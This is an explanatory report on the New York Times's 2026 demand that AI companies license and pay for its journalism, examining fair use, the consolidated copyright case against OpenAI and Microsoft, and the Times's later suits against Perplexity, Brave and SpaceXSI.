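# The New York Times's demand that AI companies pay for its journalism

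## What Kopit Levien said, and what a reader needs to know first

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that generate text. Companies build these models by processing enormous collections of writing, including news articles. Many publishers say AI companies need permission to use the articles and should pay for it. OpenAI and Microsoft say American copyright law already lets them use the articles for free. The New York Times has sued three AI companies over the issue and has licensed its work to a fourth, Amazon.

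### The statement

On September 9, 2026, Meredith Kopit Levien, chief executive of The New York Times Company, said that AI companies using the newspaper's journalism "have to pay us". She was speaking at the first Status Summit, a one-day conference run by Status, a media-business newsletter that the journalist Oliver Darcy founded. The conference took place at The Times Center in Manhattan (LoGiurato, 2026, *The Status Summit's Biggest Moments*). The programme that Status (2026) published beforehand paired Kopit Levien with Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, for half an hour on subscriptions, live events and video, and did not list AI as a topic.

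According to the media news site TheWrap, AI came up when Darcy pressed Kopit Levien on Google's AI search practices and on whether the Times had discussed them with the company. She declined to talk about any company that the Times had not already addressed in public, and would not say whether the Times might take action against Google. She instead said that a "model maker" that uses the Times's work to develop generative AI tools needs "a commercial agreement with us". "We're not letting anybody off," she added, saying the Times was "prepared to enforce our rights where necessary".

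She attached three conditions to any such agreement. The Times must give its permission, control how the company uses its journalism, and receive compensation that it considers fair and sustainable. A company that paid the Times a large sum but used the articles however it liked would therefore not meet these conditions. The Times, not a court or a regulator, would judge whether the sum was fair, as sellers who can refuse to sell ordinarily do.

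Kopit Levien had given a slightly different list earlier in 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with New York Times CEO Meredith Kopit Levien*. It included payment and control, which she said should apply to everyone who makes such work. She added that a deal with the Times must also fit its long-term strategy, which depends on direct relationships with its readers. The Times could therefore turn down a generous offer if the buyer's product would come between the newspaper and its subscribers.

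### What "have to" can mean

"They have to pay us" may be a legal claim that companies infringed the Times's copyright by copying its articles without permission, and so already owe it money. Kopit Levien means at least this, since she told Stratechery that OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity "stole our stuff" and called it copyright infringement. Whether a court agrees will depend mostly on fair use, the defense in US law that permits some copying without permission.

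The same words may be a claim about what the law ought to require. Someone can accept that the current statute lets a company build a model from news articles for free, think this unjust, and want Congress to change it. Kopit Levien's statement that high-quality journalism "deserves to be paid for" is a claim of this kind, because what people deserve can differ from what a statute gives them. A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the Times, also used moral language at the World News Media Congress in June 2026. Reuters Institute's *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how)* reports that he accused AI companies of abuses and called journalists "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" in their response.

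"Have to" may instead express a practical need, as in "you have to water the plant". At an Axios event in Cannes, Kopit Levien said that without a sustainable business model for independent journalism "there won't be anything" to move through the language models (Axios, 2026). This is an economic forecast, not a legal claim. Even if AI companies as a group need a working press, each does best when its rivals pay for one and it does not. The forecast could therefore be correct and still give no single company a reason to pay. Anyone who believes it has a reason to want a legal duty to pay, but that isn't evidence that such a duty exists.

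A court ruling could settle one of these claims without settling the others. If a judge holds that building a model from news articles is fair use, the law does not require payment for that use unless a higher court reverses. The argument for changing the law would still stand, and so would the forecast. If the Times wins, the ruling will establish that the companies owed it something for past copying, but not whether license fees can keep a newsroom running.

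### One article and the places where a company may copy it

Suppose that in May 2019 the Times ran a 1,200-word article reporting that a city had known for two years about faulty brakes on its buses. The article is invented, but it is copied in the way that both sides describe in their court papers. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* notes that the publishers divide the copying into acquisition, training, grounding, output and a fifth stage that is redacted in the public version of their brief.

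An AI company begins by acquiring text. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, collects web pages in a public archive of billions, and the bus article may well be among them. According to OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the company used a filtered version of that archive and also built its own datasets from other websites, some of which included news. Scripts then remove each page's code, leaving only the readable text. This step can also remove the page's copyright notice, which OpenAI calls a side effect, though the publishers say the company designed its scripts to do it.

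The publishers have to prove that each article ended up in the collection. They assert rights in more than 10.8 million articles, but OpenAI says their own experts identify only 6.3 million of them as used in training. To avoid disputes over doubtful matches, the Times and its allies at the Daily News group seek a ruling without trial only on articles that pass a strict comparison, PPC Land reports. At least 80 percent of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the defendants' copy, and the two texts must also share a run of 16 words.

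The next step is training, which adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what text it generates, using a large body of text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, software runs a passage through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the actual word, and shifts the parameters slightly to make the actual word more likely. The bus article is processed this way along with an immense amount of other text. Its effect is mostly a tiny change in the statistical patterns the model has learned about how English sentences are structured and which facts go together, not a stored file. But a model can also retain particular passages, especially ones that occur many times in the training text, and later reproduce them.

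A model's training text ends at some date, so the model has no information about later events. Grounding addresses this by fetching web text when a user asks a question, so that the model can answer from that text. Engineers also call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and OpenAI's version, introduced in early 2023, is called Browse. If a user asks ChatGPT whether the city's buses are safe, the system turns the question into a search query and sends it to Microsoft's search engine Bing, which returns links and short snippets. The model selects the pages that look relevant, and the system then requests their content. It may receive a whole article or have only the snippet. OpenAI says that for more than 96 percent of the Browse copies at issue, it received only Bing's snippets. The fetched text is used for one answer and does not change the model's parameters.

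Output is the text that the user sees. In the bus example, it might state in new words, with a link, that the city knew about the brakes for two years. It might also follow the article point by point, or repeat a passage word for word, which both sides call regurgitation. Copyright protects the article's wording and not the facts in it, so nobody needs the Times's permission to tell people that the brakes were faulty. A chatbot's answer can therefore convey the substance of a story that took months to report without infringing copyright, even if the company made an infringing copy at an earlier stage.

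A judge may reach different answers at different stages. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, has told the court that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not. Kopit Levien's words in September leave some doubt about how far her demand goes. Her phrase about using articles "to develop" AI tools fits acquisition and training but does not fit grounding well, even though Darcy had asked about a search product. Her interview with Stratechery removes the doubt. Asked whether training or output worried her more, she did not choose, and said that there should be a fair exchange for Times work "used in any way".

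### Licenses and fair use

What Kopit Levien calls a commercial agreement, a lawyer would call a license: permission to use a work on agreed terms, usually for payment. The owner of a copyright can normally refuse to grant one. But a company needs a license only for uses that the law reserves to the owner, and fair use is an exception to what the law reserves. A reviewer who quotes a few lines of a novel relies on it and pays nothing. To decide whether a use is fair, a court considers four factors that Congress wrote into the Copyright Act:

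- The purpose and character of the use. The court asks whether the use is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that the copier has a different purpose from the original's or gives the material a different character. OpenAI says that the publishers wrote their articles to engage human readers, while it used them to distill patterns of language and facts about the world.
- The nature of the copied work. Factual writing gets weaker protection than fiction. This favors the companies in the case of the bus article, although its sentences are still somebody's original prose.
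- The amount taken, judged against the work as a whole. A company that trains on an article generally copies all of it.
- The effect on the market for the work, or on its value. If people read a chatbot's answer in place of the article, or if AI companies would otherwise have bought licenses, the copying may have cost the Times money.

Judges weigh the factors together without a formula, though the purpose of the use and the effect on the market tend to decide the case. The outcome can also depend on who has the burden of proof. The publishers argue that OpenAI and Microsoft have the burden of proof on market harm, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). If they are right, weak evidence about lost readers hurts the companies more than it hurts the Times.

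### The case in Manhattan

Five sets of news publishers are suing OpenAI in federal court in Manhattan: the Times; the Daily News group, whose papers include the Chicago Tribune and The Denver Post; Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag; the Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes Mother Jones; and The Intercept. The Times and the Daily News group are also suing Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime partner. District Judge Sidney Stein is hearing these suits and the book authors' suits against OpenAI, because a dozen similar cases were brought together in that court in April 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

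Five days before the Status Summit, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge may give only when the important facts are not in real dispute. Both sides therefore argue that those facts are settled, but each says the law favors it. Stein can deny all three motions and leave the disputed facts to a jury, or divide the case, for instance by ruling on training and sending output to trial.

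The publishers' motion already makes this division. They seek judgment on grounding and output only against Microsoft, because they believe the court must resolve a pending request for sanctions before it can consider those claims against OpenAI. A ruling on the motions could therefore settle much about training without deciding whether OpenAI must pay for what its chatbot fetches and displays.

When Kopit Levien spoke, the motions had just been filed, and the US Justice Department had submitted a brief supporting OpenAI six days before the summit. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* reported that a ruling was likely some months away and that any trial would follow in 2027. The publishers answered the companies' motions on October 23. Final replies were due on November 6, according to a schedule reported in March by ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing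 gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). Stein had not set a hearing date as of that report. On November 6, he allowed 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals into the case. On November 11, Hendrix still described fair use as a question the judge would soon take up.

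## The Times's case for permission, control and payment

The fullest version of the Times's argument is the speech that Sulzberger gave on June 1, 2026 to the World News Media Congress, whose delegates ran news organizations in more than 60 countries. The illustrator Steve Brodner, in *The Speech We Have Needed*, reprinted the text. Kopit Levien added a cost figure in August. Graham James, a spokesperson for the newspaper, restated the claim in September after the Justice Department sided with OpenAI. None of them set it out in numbered steps, but their statements fit together like this:

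1. Original reporting is expensive, and fewer and fewer organizations do it on a large scale.
2. AI companies build their products with this reporting and need a continuing supply of it.
3. Those products compete with the journalism that went into them.
4. Copyright lets the owner of a work choose whether others may use it, and how.
5. Some AI companies already pay for journalism, and the rest can afford to.

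If these arguments are right, a company that uses Times journalism needs the newspaper's permission, must accept limits on how it uses the articles, and must pay.

The legal argument depends on the fourth premise. The first three alone describe a business that spends heavily while a rival benefits, which happens in many industries without anyone owing anything. Combined with the fourth, they become reasons for a judge not to find an exception and for Congress not to create one. The fifth addresses the concern that asking permission is impractical.

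### What the reporting costs and who depends on it

Kopit Levien told Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast that the Times had spent close to $2 billion in the previous year to produce about half a million works, PPC Land reports. The interview was published on August 10. Sulzberger had put 2025 spending at slightly more than $2 billion, for slightly fewer works. Both sets of figures average about $4,000 per work.

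That average covers photographs, videos and podcasts as well as articles, so it is a poor guide to what any one story costs. The total also seems to include much more than reporters' pay. About 3,000 people at the company work in journalism and content production, and $2 billion would come to more than $600,000 for each of them. Neither executive broke the figure down, but some of the rest probably goes to drivers, security and insurance in places like Ukraine, where the Times had more than 70 journalists and support staff in 2025.

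The $4,000 cost of the article in the bus example supports the argument that publishers may produce less of such work if rivals can use it for free. But high costs do not by themselves entitle the Times to payment. The expensive part was discovering that the city knew about the brakes, and copyright does not cover that fact. The $4,000 is also not the price of using the article, since subscribers and advertisers have already covered that cost and an extra copy costs the Times nothing to make.

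Kopit Levien compared the $2 billion with the tens or hundreds of billions that AI developers spend on talent, computing and power. Sulzberger based much of his speech on the same comparison. He named four ingredients of an AI model: talent, computing power, energy and data. He said AI companies offer engineers huge pay packages, buy chips and pay for electricity, but take data without consent or payment.

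The comparison between journalism and chips or engineering work is imperfect. A factory loses a chip when someone steals it, but the Times still has its article after OpenAI copies it. Engineers and chipmakers also get paid because they can refuse to supply AI companies, and the court has to decide whether the Times can refuse too. The comparison is still a good response to any claim that AI companies can't afford to pay for journalism.

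Sulzberger's speech offers three pieces of evidence that AI companies depend on journalism. News publishers own five of the top ten sites used to train some of the most popular models. The Times was the largest source of proprietary material in one major dataset. A Microsoft vice president said that premium content "meaningfully improves response quality". This evidence shows that developers value news, but it does not show how much worse a model would be without the Times, because the largest source in an enormous collection can still be a small part of it.

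The claim about a continuing supply is stronger for grounding than for training. OpenAI's lawyers point out that more than 95 percent of the Times works at issue appeared before OpenAI existed, and two-thirds before 1981, according to PPC Land. A company that wanted only those articles wouldn't need a working newsroom today, but a chatbot can't answer questions about this morning's news unless a newsroom, its own company's or another organization's, has reported it.

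### Competition with a newspaper that is growing

Sulzberger said he would welcome competition from technology companies that hired their own reporters, but he objects to them competing by using other people's reporting. In his account, search engines took most of the advertising money but sent readers to news sites in return, while a chatbot that answers the question itself keeps the reader as well. The Times's lawyers similarly accuse OpenAI and Microsoft in their complaint of trying to "free-ride" on the newspaper's investment to build "substitutive products", according to ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026). How many readers have switched is disputed.

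The Times itself is doing well. In The New York Times Company's *Q2 2026 New York Times Co Earnings Call* (2026), executives told investors that revenue had grown 11 percent in a year and digital advertising 21 percent. The company had added 280,000 digital subscribers in three months, bringing its total subscribers to 13.4 million. Profit for the quarter was $93.4 million on revenue of $762.5 million, according to AP's *New York Times* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers cite the newspaper's growth in their brief because it is awkward for a plaintiff that alleges harm.

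Kopit Levien said on the call that the Times "isn't immune" to the loss of traffic from big technology platforms but has built up resilience through products that people seek out directly and several sources of revenue. Sulzberger, by contrast, warned in June that publishers who feel fine now are seeing only the early swells of a tsunami. One good quarter isn't enough to disprove that forecast. The publishers' lawyers call the point legally irrelevant because, in their view, the publishers don't bear the burden of proof on market harm.

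Growth doesn't settle the question, because the Times might have grown faster if chatbots did not exist. Its totals also combine news with games, recipes, sports and shopping advice, so they can't be used to isolate changes in demand for news. Still, an investor looking for damage from AI would find little sign of it. A JPMorgan analyst asked about the forecast that digital subscription revenue would grow 12 to 15 percent in the third quarter, after growing 16 percent in the second. Will Bardeen, the chief financial officer, pointed in part to The Mini, a small crossword that the Times had put behind its paywall a year earlier. He did not mention AI. The third premise therefore fits the Times less well than it fits the weaker publishers for whom Sulzberger was also speaking.

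### Why the Times wants control as well as money

The Justice Department told the court that the benefits of training language models "far outweigh any competitive harm". James replied that AI and creators can both thrive, and that AI companies need only pay fairly for what they use, "as copyright law requires". The claim that the law requires payment is the fourth premise, the one OpenAI disputes, and James's statement includes no argument for it.

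Sulzberger did argue for it, by taking up the companies' reasons for not paying:

- To the point that nobody owns facts, he answered that a chatbot has facts to offer only because its maker copied whole articles, wording included. The companies did copy whole articles, but a judge still has to decide whether copying an article to get at its facts is fair use.
- To the complaint that deals are slow and costly, he answered that data centers and power plants are far slower and costlier. This is convincing for a few hundred large publishers. It is less so for the owners of millions of small websites, whom a developer would first have to find.
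- To the warning that paying would hand the AI race to China, he answered that America weakens itself by giving up the intellectual property protections behind its creative industries.
- On fair use itself, he said that the doctrine does not allow copying that harms and replaces the original. If the copying does replace the original, he has a strong point under the fourth factor. That makes his legal argument depend on the third premise, where the Times's own figures help him least.

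The Times wants to keep its power to refuse a license even when the fee is large. Suppose an AI company offered a large annual fee to use every Times article as it liked. Its chatbot could then give users a full account of the bus scandal, updated daily, for less than the price of a Times subscription. The fee would have to make up for readers who canceled their subscriptions or never bought one as a result. When the contract came up for renewal, the AI company would have the readers and the Times would be in a worse position to bargain. If the Times kept control, it could instead allow the chatbot to show a headline, two sentences and a link.

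Kopit Levien said on the earnings call that the Times is always "calibrating" between making its work widely available so that people can sample it and making sure the samples don't become substitutes. This explains why she treats control and price as separate conditions. A higher price can compensate for some lost readers without bringing them back.

Sulzberger's complaints about accuracy give the Times another reason to seek control, although he did not connect them to licensing terms. He cited research by the European Broadcasting Union, which found that leading AI assistants significantly misrepresented the news in nearly half of their answers. If a chatbot garbles a Times story and attributes it to the Times, a fee does not correct the answer, but a contract could require corrections or forbid some uses.

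Sulzberger similarly advised other publishers to ask, before they sign a deal, whether the payment comes close to fair value and whether they keep any meaningful say over how their work is used. This position rules out some compromises that would bring in money. If Congress set a fixed fee and let any company that paid it use the articles, the Times would earn money from AI companies but couldn't refuse them permission.

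### Companies that pay, and the Times as a customer

Rob Kelly, who tracks agreements between AI companies and publishers, had logged 99 of them by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). The Times's own agreement with Amazon shows that the newspaper and at least one large technology company could agree on terms. On whether other companies can afford to pay, Sulzberger noted that private investment in American AI reached nearly $350 billion in 2025. He estimated that less than half of 1 percent of this, or under $1.75 billion, goes to the people and companies that create the data. He acknowledged that the estimate is rough because publishers rarely disclose their terms.

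The deals show that licensing is possible, which counters any claim by an AI company that it is not. They are weaker evidence that AI companies have a duty to pay, since a company may sign a deal to get clean, current text or to avoid a lawsuit while believing it owes nothing. Sulzberger himself complained that AI companies publicize their deals and then tell courts and lawmakers that they have no obligation to pay. Kelly also finds that training is becoming a smaller part of the agreements, so they may be better evidence of a market for fetching and displaying current articles than of a market for training on old ones.

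The Times also pays AI companies. OpenAI argues in its brief that the publishers suing it use its models, according to a summary by Jason Kint, head of the publishers' trade group Digital Content Next. The Times's newsroom built an AI tool to search roughly three million pages of files on Jeffrey Epstein, and it used AI to sort aerial photographs to count tennis courts that had become pickleball courts. Many of the company's product developers have AI coding tools. In The NewsGuild's *Inside AI negotiations at The New York Times*, Isaac Aronow, an associate editor on the games team, said that management is pushing staff to use an AI assistant called Glean, and that they use Google's Gemini "for a lot of stuff".

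Sulzberger said in his speech that newsrooms should use AI aggressively and responsibly, and he faulted the companies' behavior rather than the technology. That answers the charge that the Times is against AI. A direct answer to OpenAI's narrower point, about the plaintiffs' use of OpenAI's models, is hard to find in the newspaper's public statements.

The Times's use of AI is weak evidence of hypocrisy. A customer who pays for a product does not give its maker the right to use the customer's property for free, and the Times is asking to be treated like any other supplier. But its use of AI for research may help OpenAI by supporting the claim that the models serve a different purpose from the articles used to train them, since a tool that finds patterns in millions of pages does something that a newspaper article does not. The Times's use of Google's Gemini is also awkward because Kopit Levien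 says that every model maker needs an agreement, yet she would not discuss Google in September.

### Who inside journalism would receive the money

News executives have a commercial interest in Sulzberger's cause, as The New Republic observed. Their interests differ, though. Axios' *NYT CEO confident in legal battles against OpenAI/Microsoft, Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Times had spent $20 million on AI-related legal fees by June, which few news companies could afford. An AI company that buys news may get most of what it needs from a handful of big publishers.

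Sulzberger himself said that many smaller organizations whose work AI companies have used have not been offered payment, and that most publishers expect no significant income from AI. He doubted that licensing would make up for lost readers and revenue even at the organizations that do get paid. He proposed that publishers act together by joining court briefs, working through trade associations, and lobbying for stronger copyright and for rules that make AI companies disclose what they use. A favorable precedent would help a small newspaper, which could cite the ruling without having paid for the case, but the newspaper would still need a lawyer and a buyer for its work. Sulzberger's requests to legislators did not include a fund or collective license that would send money to publishers too small to negotiate alone.

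Staff and management at the Times disagree about who should share the money. The Times Guild, which represents nearly 1,500 employees according to its parent union, the Communications Workers of America, has asked for a share of what the company earns by licensing their work for AI training. Aronow, who sits on the Guild's bargaining committee, told The NewsGuild that under the current contract he receives a percentage if the Times licenses one of his articles in Brazil, but nothing if it licenses the whole archive to an AI company. He said management struck out the proposal and kept language that allows it to sell the work for training.

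Marc Lacey, a managing editor, replied for management in writing. He said that Times journalists are among the best paid in the industry and that licensing revenue lets the company invest in its newsroom, where it has added hundreds of jobs in recent years. This fits the first premise, because money spent on new reporters funds reporting. But his reply does not commit the company to spending future AI income the same way.

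The Guild wants control too. CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) reports that one of its proposals would let reporters remove their bylines if editors used AI on a story without their knowledge. Management rejected or altered most of the Guild's AI proposals at a session on April 27, although it has agreed not to make digital replicas of staff without their permission. A Times spokesperson said the company favors safeguards but wants flexibility as the technology changes. The dispute was still going on eight days after Kopit Levien's appearance at the Status Summit. *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala* (Katz, 2026) reports that union members handed fliers to guests outside the gala.

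Other newsrooms have had similar quarrels. After The Atlantic announced its deal with OpenAI, dozens of unionized staff signed a protest letter, according to CJR, and the union at Business Insider asked to see the details of the parent company's agreement.

The Guild is asking the Times for much the same things that the Times is asking of AI companies: consent, some control and a share of the proceeds. The legal positions differ because in the United States an employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff write at work. Under the fourth premise, the choice belongs to the owner, and for most Times articles the owner is the company. James accused the AI companies of stealing the work of "countless American creators", but a license fee would go to the publisher, and a reporter would receive part of it only if a contract required it or management chose to share it. What freelancers are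 owed depends on the rights they kept when they sold each piece. The Times does not appear to have said publicly whether freelancers would receive anything.

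## How the Times has enforced its rights and whom it has licensed

When Kopit Levien said in September 2026 that the Times would enforce its rights, the paper already had suits pending against OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, a company that answers questions with text from the web. It has since sued Brave, which runs a browser and a search engine, and SpaceXSI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok chatbot.

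### The talks and the first lawsuit

The Times says it raised its concerns with OpenAI and Microsoft in April 2023 and tried to negotiate. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the company negotiated in good faith and learned of the suit on December 27, 2023 by reading about it in the Times. In an earlier blog post, from January 2024, OpenAI said the talks were about showing Times material in ChatGPT with attribution, and that it had told the newspaper no single source contributed much to training. By that account, OpenAI was open to a deal over display but did not think it owed anything for training.

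The Times accused both companies of copying millions of its articles to build their models, and of selling products that repeat or closely summarize them. It asked for damages in the billions of dollars and for the destruction of models and training sets that contain its work. It also brought several secondary claims:

- contributory infringement, meaning that the companies helped their users to infringe;
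- removal of copyright notices, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids when someone does it intentionally and in aid of infringement;
- unfair competition;
- trademark dilution, over poor or inaccurate text that carried the Times's name.

OpenAI answered in February 2024 that training is fair use and that the Times had manipulated its prompts to make ChatGPT repeat articles.

### What Stein dismissed and what he kept

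In an April 4, 2025 opinion, Stein allowed the main claim that the companies themselves infringed by copying the articles. He also kept the contributory and trademark claims, according to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025). He noted that the Times had attached more than 100 pages of allegedly infringing answers to its complaint. He dismissed the unfair competition claim for good.

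According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), Stein dismissed the claims that Microsoft had removed copyright notices in all three newspaper suits then before him. He dismissed the same claims against OpenAI in the Times's suit but kept them in the suits by the Daily News group and the Center for Investigative Reporting. The dismissals were without prejudice, so a plaintiff may try again with better allegations.

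Another part of the opinion helps the companies. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Stein held that two works are not legally similar when they share only facts and ideas.

The case narrowed again in 2026, after a Supreme Court ruling involving the internet provider Cox Communications limited when a company is liable for its users' infringement. OpenAI asked Stein for judgment on the contributory infringement claims, and on June 25 the publishers asked to drop some of them and rewrite others, according to Mealey's *News Plaintiffs Ask To Amend Contributory Copyright Claims Against Microsoft* (2026). On August 6, Stein dismissed for good the claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to users' infringement. He also dismissed the trademark dilution claims of the Times and the Daily News group, according to ChatGPT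 Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies news plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

The two newspaper groups had wanted to allege that Microsoft was more deeply involved in training OpenAI's models. Stein refused to let them because they had not justified changing their theory so late, according to Whitford (2026) in *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers*.

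These rulings have narrowed the case, and OpenAI presents them as evidence that it does not hold up under scrutiny. But the claim closest to Kopit Levien's demand, that the companies copied articles without permission, has survived both rounds. The loss of the trademark claim matters more for control than for payment, because the Times can no longer use this case to seek a trademark remedy when ChatGPT garbles a story and puts the newspaper's name on it.

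### The fight over ChatGPT conversations

The publishers needed records of real conversations to show the responses ChatGPT gives its users. In May 2024, they asked OpenAI for the conversations relating to their articles. OpenAI replied that it could not readily search its archive because it compresses old conversations and would have to decompress billions of them to find every mention of the Times.

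The two sides then bargained over a sample of conversations. OpenAI (2025) recounts in a brief filed with Stein that the publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million. OpenAI expected to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, but the publishers wanted all 20 million. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to produce all of them with identifying details removed.

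OpenAI objected on its users' behalf, arguing that removing names and numbers does not make a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status any less private. The publishers themselves estimated that at most 0.006 percent of conversations related to their work, so OpenAI proposed searching for those and using only summary data about the rest. It also pointed out that Wang had protected the Times's records of its staff's chats with OpenAI's models.

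Wang answered that the other conversations mattered too, because they could support OpenAI's defense by showing what else people do with ChatGPT. She considered the burden on OpenAI and its users minimal. Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026, Law360 reports.

OpenAI's comparison with the Times's staff is fair, since its users are not parties to the case and had no chance to object. But Wang was right about relevance, because OpenAI later relied on the full sample to argue that ChatGPT rarely repeats news articles. Checking how often it does so requires both the number of conversations that repeat articles and the total number of conversations. The narrower search that OpenAI proposed could probably have supplied both numbers without giving the publishers every conversation in the sample.

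In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to block regurgitation. She also gave the plaintiffs parts of a journal kept by OpenAI's president, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She put off a decision on the plaintiffs' request for sanctions.

On July 9, the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their articles in its training data and in ChatGPT's output, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If the second accusation is true, OpenAI's 2024 statement that it could not readily search its archive looks misleading. It might still have been accurate, because a tool that searches training data or new output would not necessarily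 work on the archive's compressed records.

The deletion charge could affect the result, because a judge who finds that a company destroyed electronic evidence to keep it from its opponent can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavorable to the company. That helps explain why the publishers want the sanctions request decided first.

OpenAI in turn accuses the Times of deleting evidence of how the paper's staff used OpenAI's models. In September 2026, it complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had cited a study without disclosing that they had paid for it. By OpenAI's account, the court granted its motion in October and the plaintiffs withdrew the study.

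### What each side wants from the judge

In its September 4 motion, OpenAI asks Stein to rule that both training and Browse are fair use. Alternatively, it argues that publishers who had not yet blocked its browsing software had in effect allowed it to fetch their pages. It also wants the remaining DMCA claims thrown out. Microsoft seeks judgment on every claim against it. It told the court that using news articles to train the model behind its Copilot assistant is fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*.

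The publishers want Stein to reject the fair use defense and find the companies liable. They also want him to rule that statutory damages apply per article, not per issue of the newspaper, PPC Land reports. The law sets statutory damages for each infringed work, and an owner can collect them without proving any loss. The usual minimum is $750 per work, but a compilation legally counts as one work, and a newspaper issue is arguably a compilation.

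The minimum damages could depend heavily on whether the Times can collect for each article or only once per daily issue. The Times asserts rights in 6,030,928 articles published between 1928 and 2024. At the minimum of $750 per work, those articles would come to about $4.5 billion, while the daily issues from those years would come to about $27 million. Neither figure is a prediction of the award, because the Times would collect only for works that qualify and that it proves the companies infringed, and a jury can go far above the minimum, up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was willful.

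According to PayAuthors, the publishers argued in their 76-page answer of October 23 that the companies had no justification for copying news, because the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need it to generalize. This seems to conflict with Sulzberger's speech, in which he told other publishers that AI companies depend on journalism. Both statements can be true if the companies depend on news for grounding and not for training. But the publishers' argument also seems to imply that their articles are worth less as training material.

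OpenAI and Microsoft have both asked to argue their motions in person. As of September, Stein had not set a date. The case was ongoing on December 8, a month after the deadline for final replies, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New York Times sues Musk’s SpaceXSI for copyright infringement over AI training* (2026).

### Perplexity and Brave

The Times sued Perplexity in federal court in Manhattan in December 2025, after asking it repeatedly to stop using Times articles. This suit is mostly about grounding and output, while the OpenAI case centers on training. The Times alleges that Perplexity copies its articles, including paywalled ones, and uses them to write answers that replace a visit to the newspaper. It also alleges that Perplexity invents information and displays it beside the Times's trademarks. It wants damages and a court order to stop these practices.

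Perplexity responded publicly that publishers have been suing new technology companies for a hundred years, since radio, and that it has never worked. In a similar suit by CNN, Perplexity argues that it cannot be liable for the automated responses its "answer engine" gives to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*.

That argument could greatly harm publishers if judges accept it. Courts generally hold a company directly liable only for copies it made itself. If judges decide that the user made an infringing answer, the publisher has to show that the company contributed to the user's infringement, which the Supreme Court has just made harder. The argument is much weaker against copies a company makes before anyone asks a question, such as articles stored in an index.

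The Times sued Brave in Manhattan on November 2, 2026, eight weeks after Kopit Levien's statement, over the company's index of web pages. The publishers of the Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and the Orlando Sentinel filed their own suit the same day. Brave's software copies web pages into an index of tens of billions of pages, and the company sells AI developers access to it for $5 per 1,000 searches, according to Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026). Katz (2026) reports in *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Brave Over AI Copyright Claims* that the newspapers allege Brave also got around their paywalls.

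The plaintiffs name Anthropic, Perplexity and xAI (now SpaceXSI) among Brave's customers. None of the three is a defendant in these suits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (2026). In their complaint, the Daily News publishers call Brave an AI "fence", meaning a dealer in stolen goods.

Brave says that it does what every search engine does. But when the Times tested Brave's service for developers, it got back 1,291 of the 1,295 words of one article, according to Rijo (2026), in *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers*. An ordinary search engine shows a headline, a snippet and a link. This was a single article, which the Times picked, so it is weak evidence of how often Brave supplies whole articles.

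The suit matters to the Times's licensing plans because an AI company that can get the text of an article for half a cent a search has little reason to negotiate with the newspaper. The Times has also added a claim, unrelated to AI or copying, for the money that Brave made by blocking the newspaper's advertisements and showing its own.

### SpaceXSI

On December 7, 2026, the Times sued SpaceXSI in federal court in San Francisco. The paper appears to be the first US news outlet to sue the company over AI training. The Times alleges that SpaceXSI trained Grok on millions of its articles without permission, and that the chatbot recites Times articles, summarizes them closely and imitates their style. It also objects to Grok's grounding feature. SpaceXSI promotes Grok as a way to follow breaking news, and the Times says this takes readers from its own sites.

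*The New York Times sues Musk’s SpaceXSI over Grok’s AI training* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Times wants billions of dollars, a permanent injunction, and the destruction of every Grok model and training set that contains its work.

The 41-page complaint makes two claims, copyright infringement and the removal of copyright notices. It leaves out trademark dilution, a claim the Times had just lost in Manhattan. Otherwise, it resembles the OpenAI case more than the Perplexity case, because it covers training as well as grounding and output.

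To show that the infringement was willful, the Times quotes a remark Musk made at its DealBook conference in November 2023: "These AIs are all trained on copyrighted data. Obviously." The remark is useful evidence that Musk knew about the copying in general, but weaker evidence that he thought it was illegal, because someone who believes training is fair use could say the same thing.

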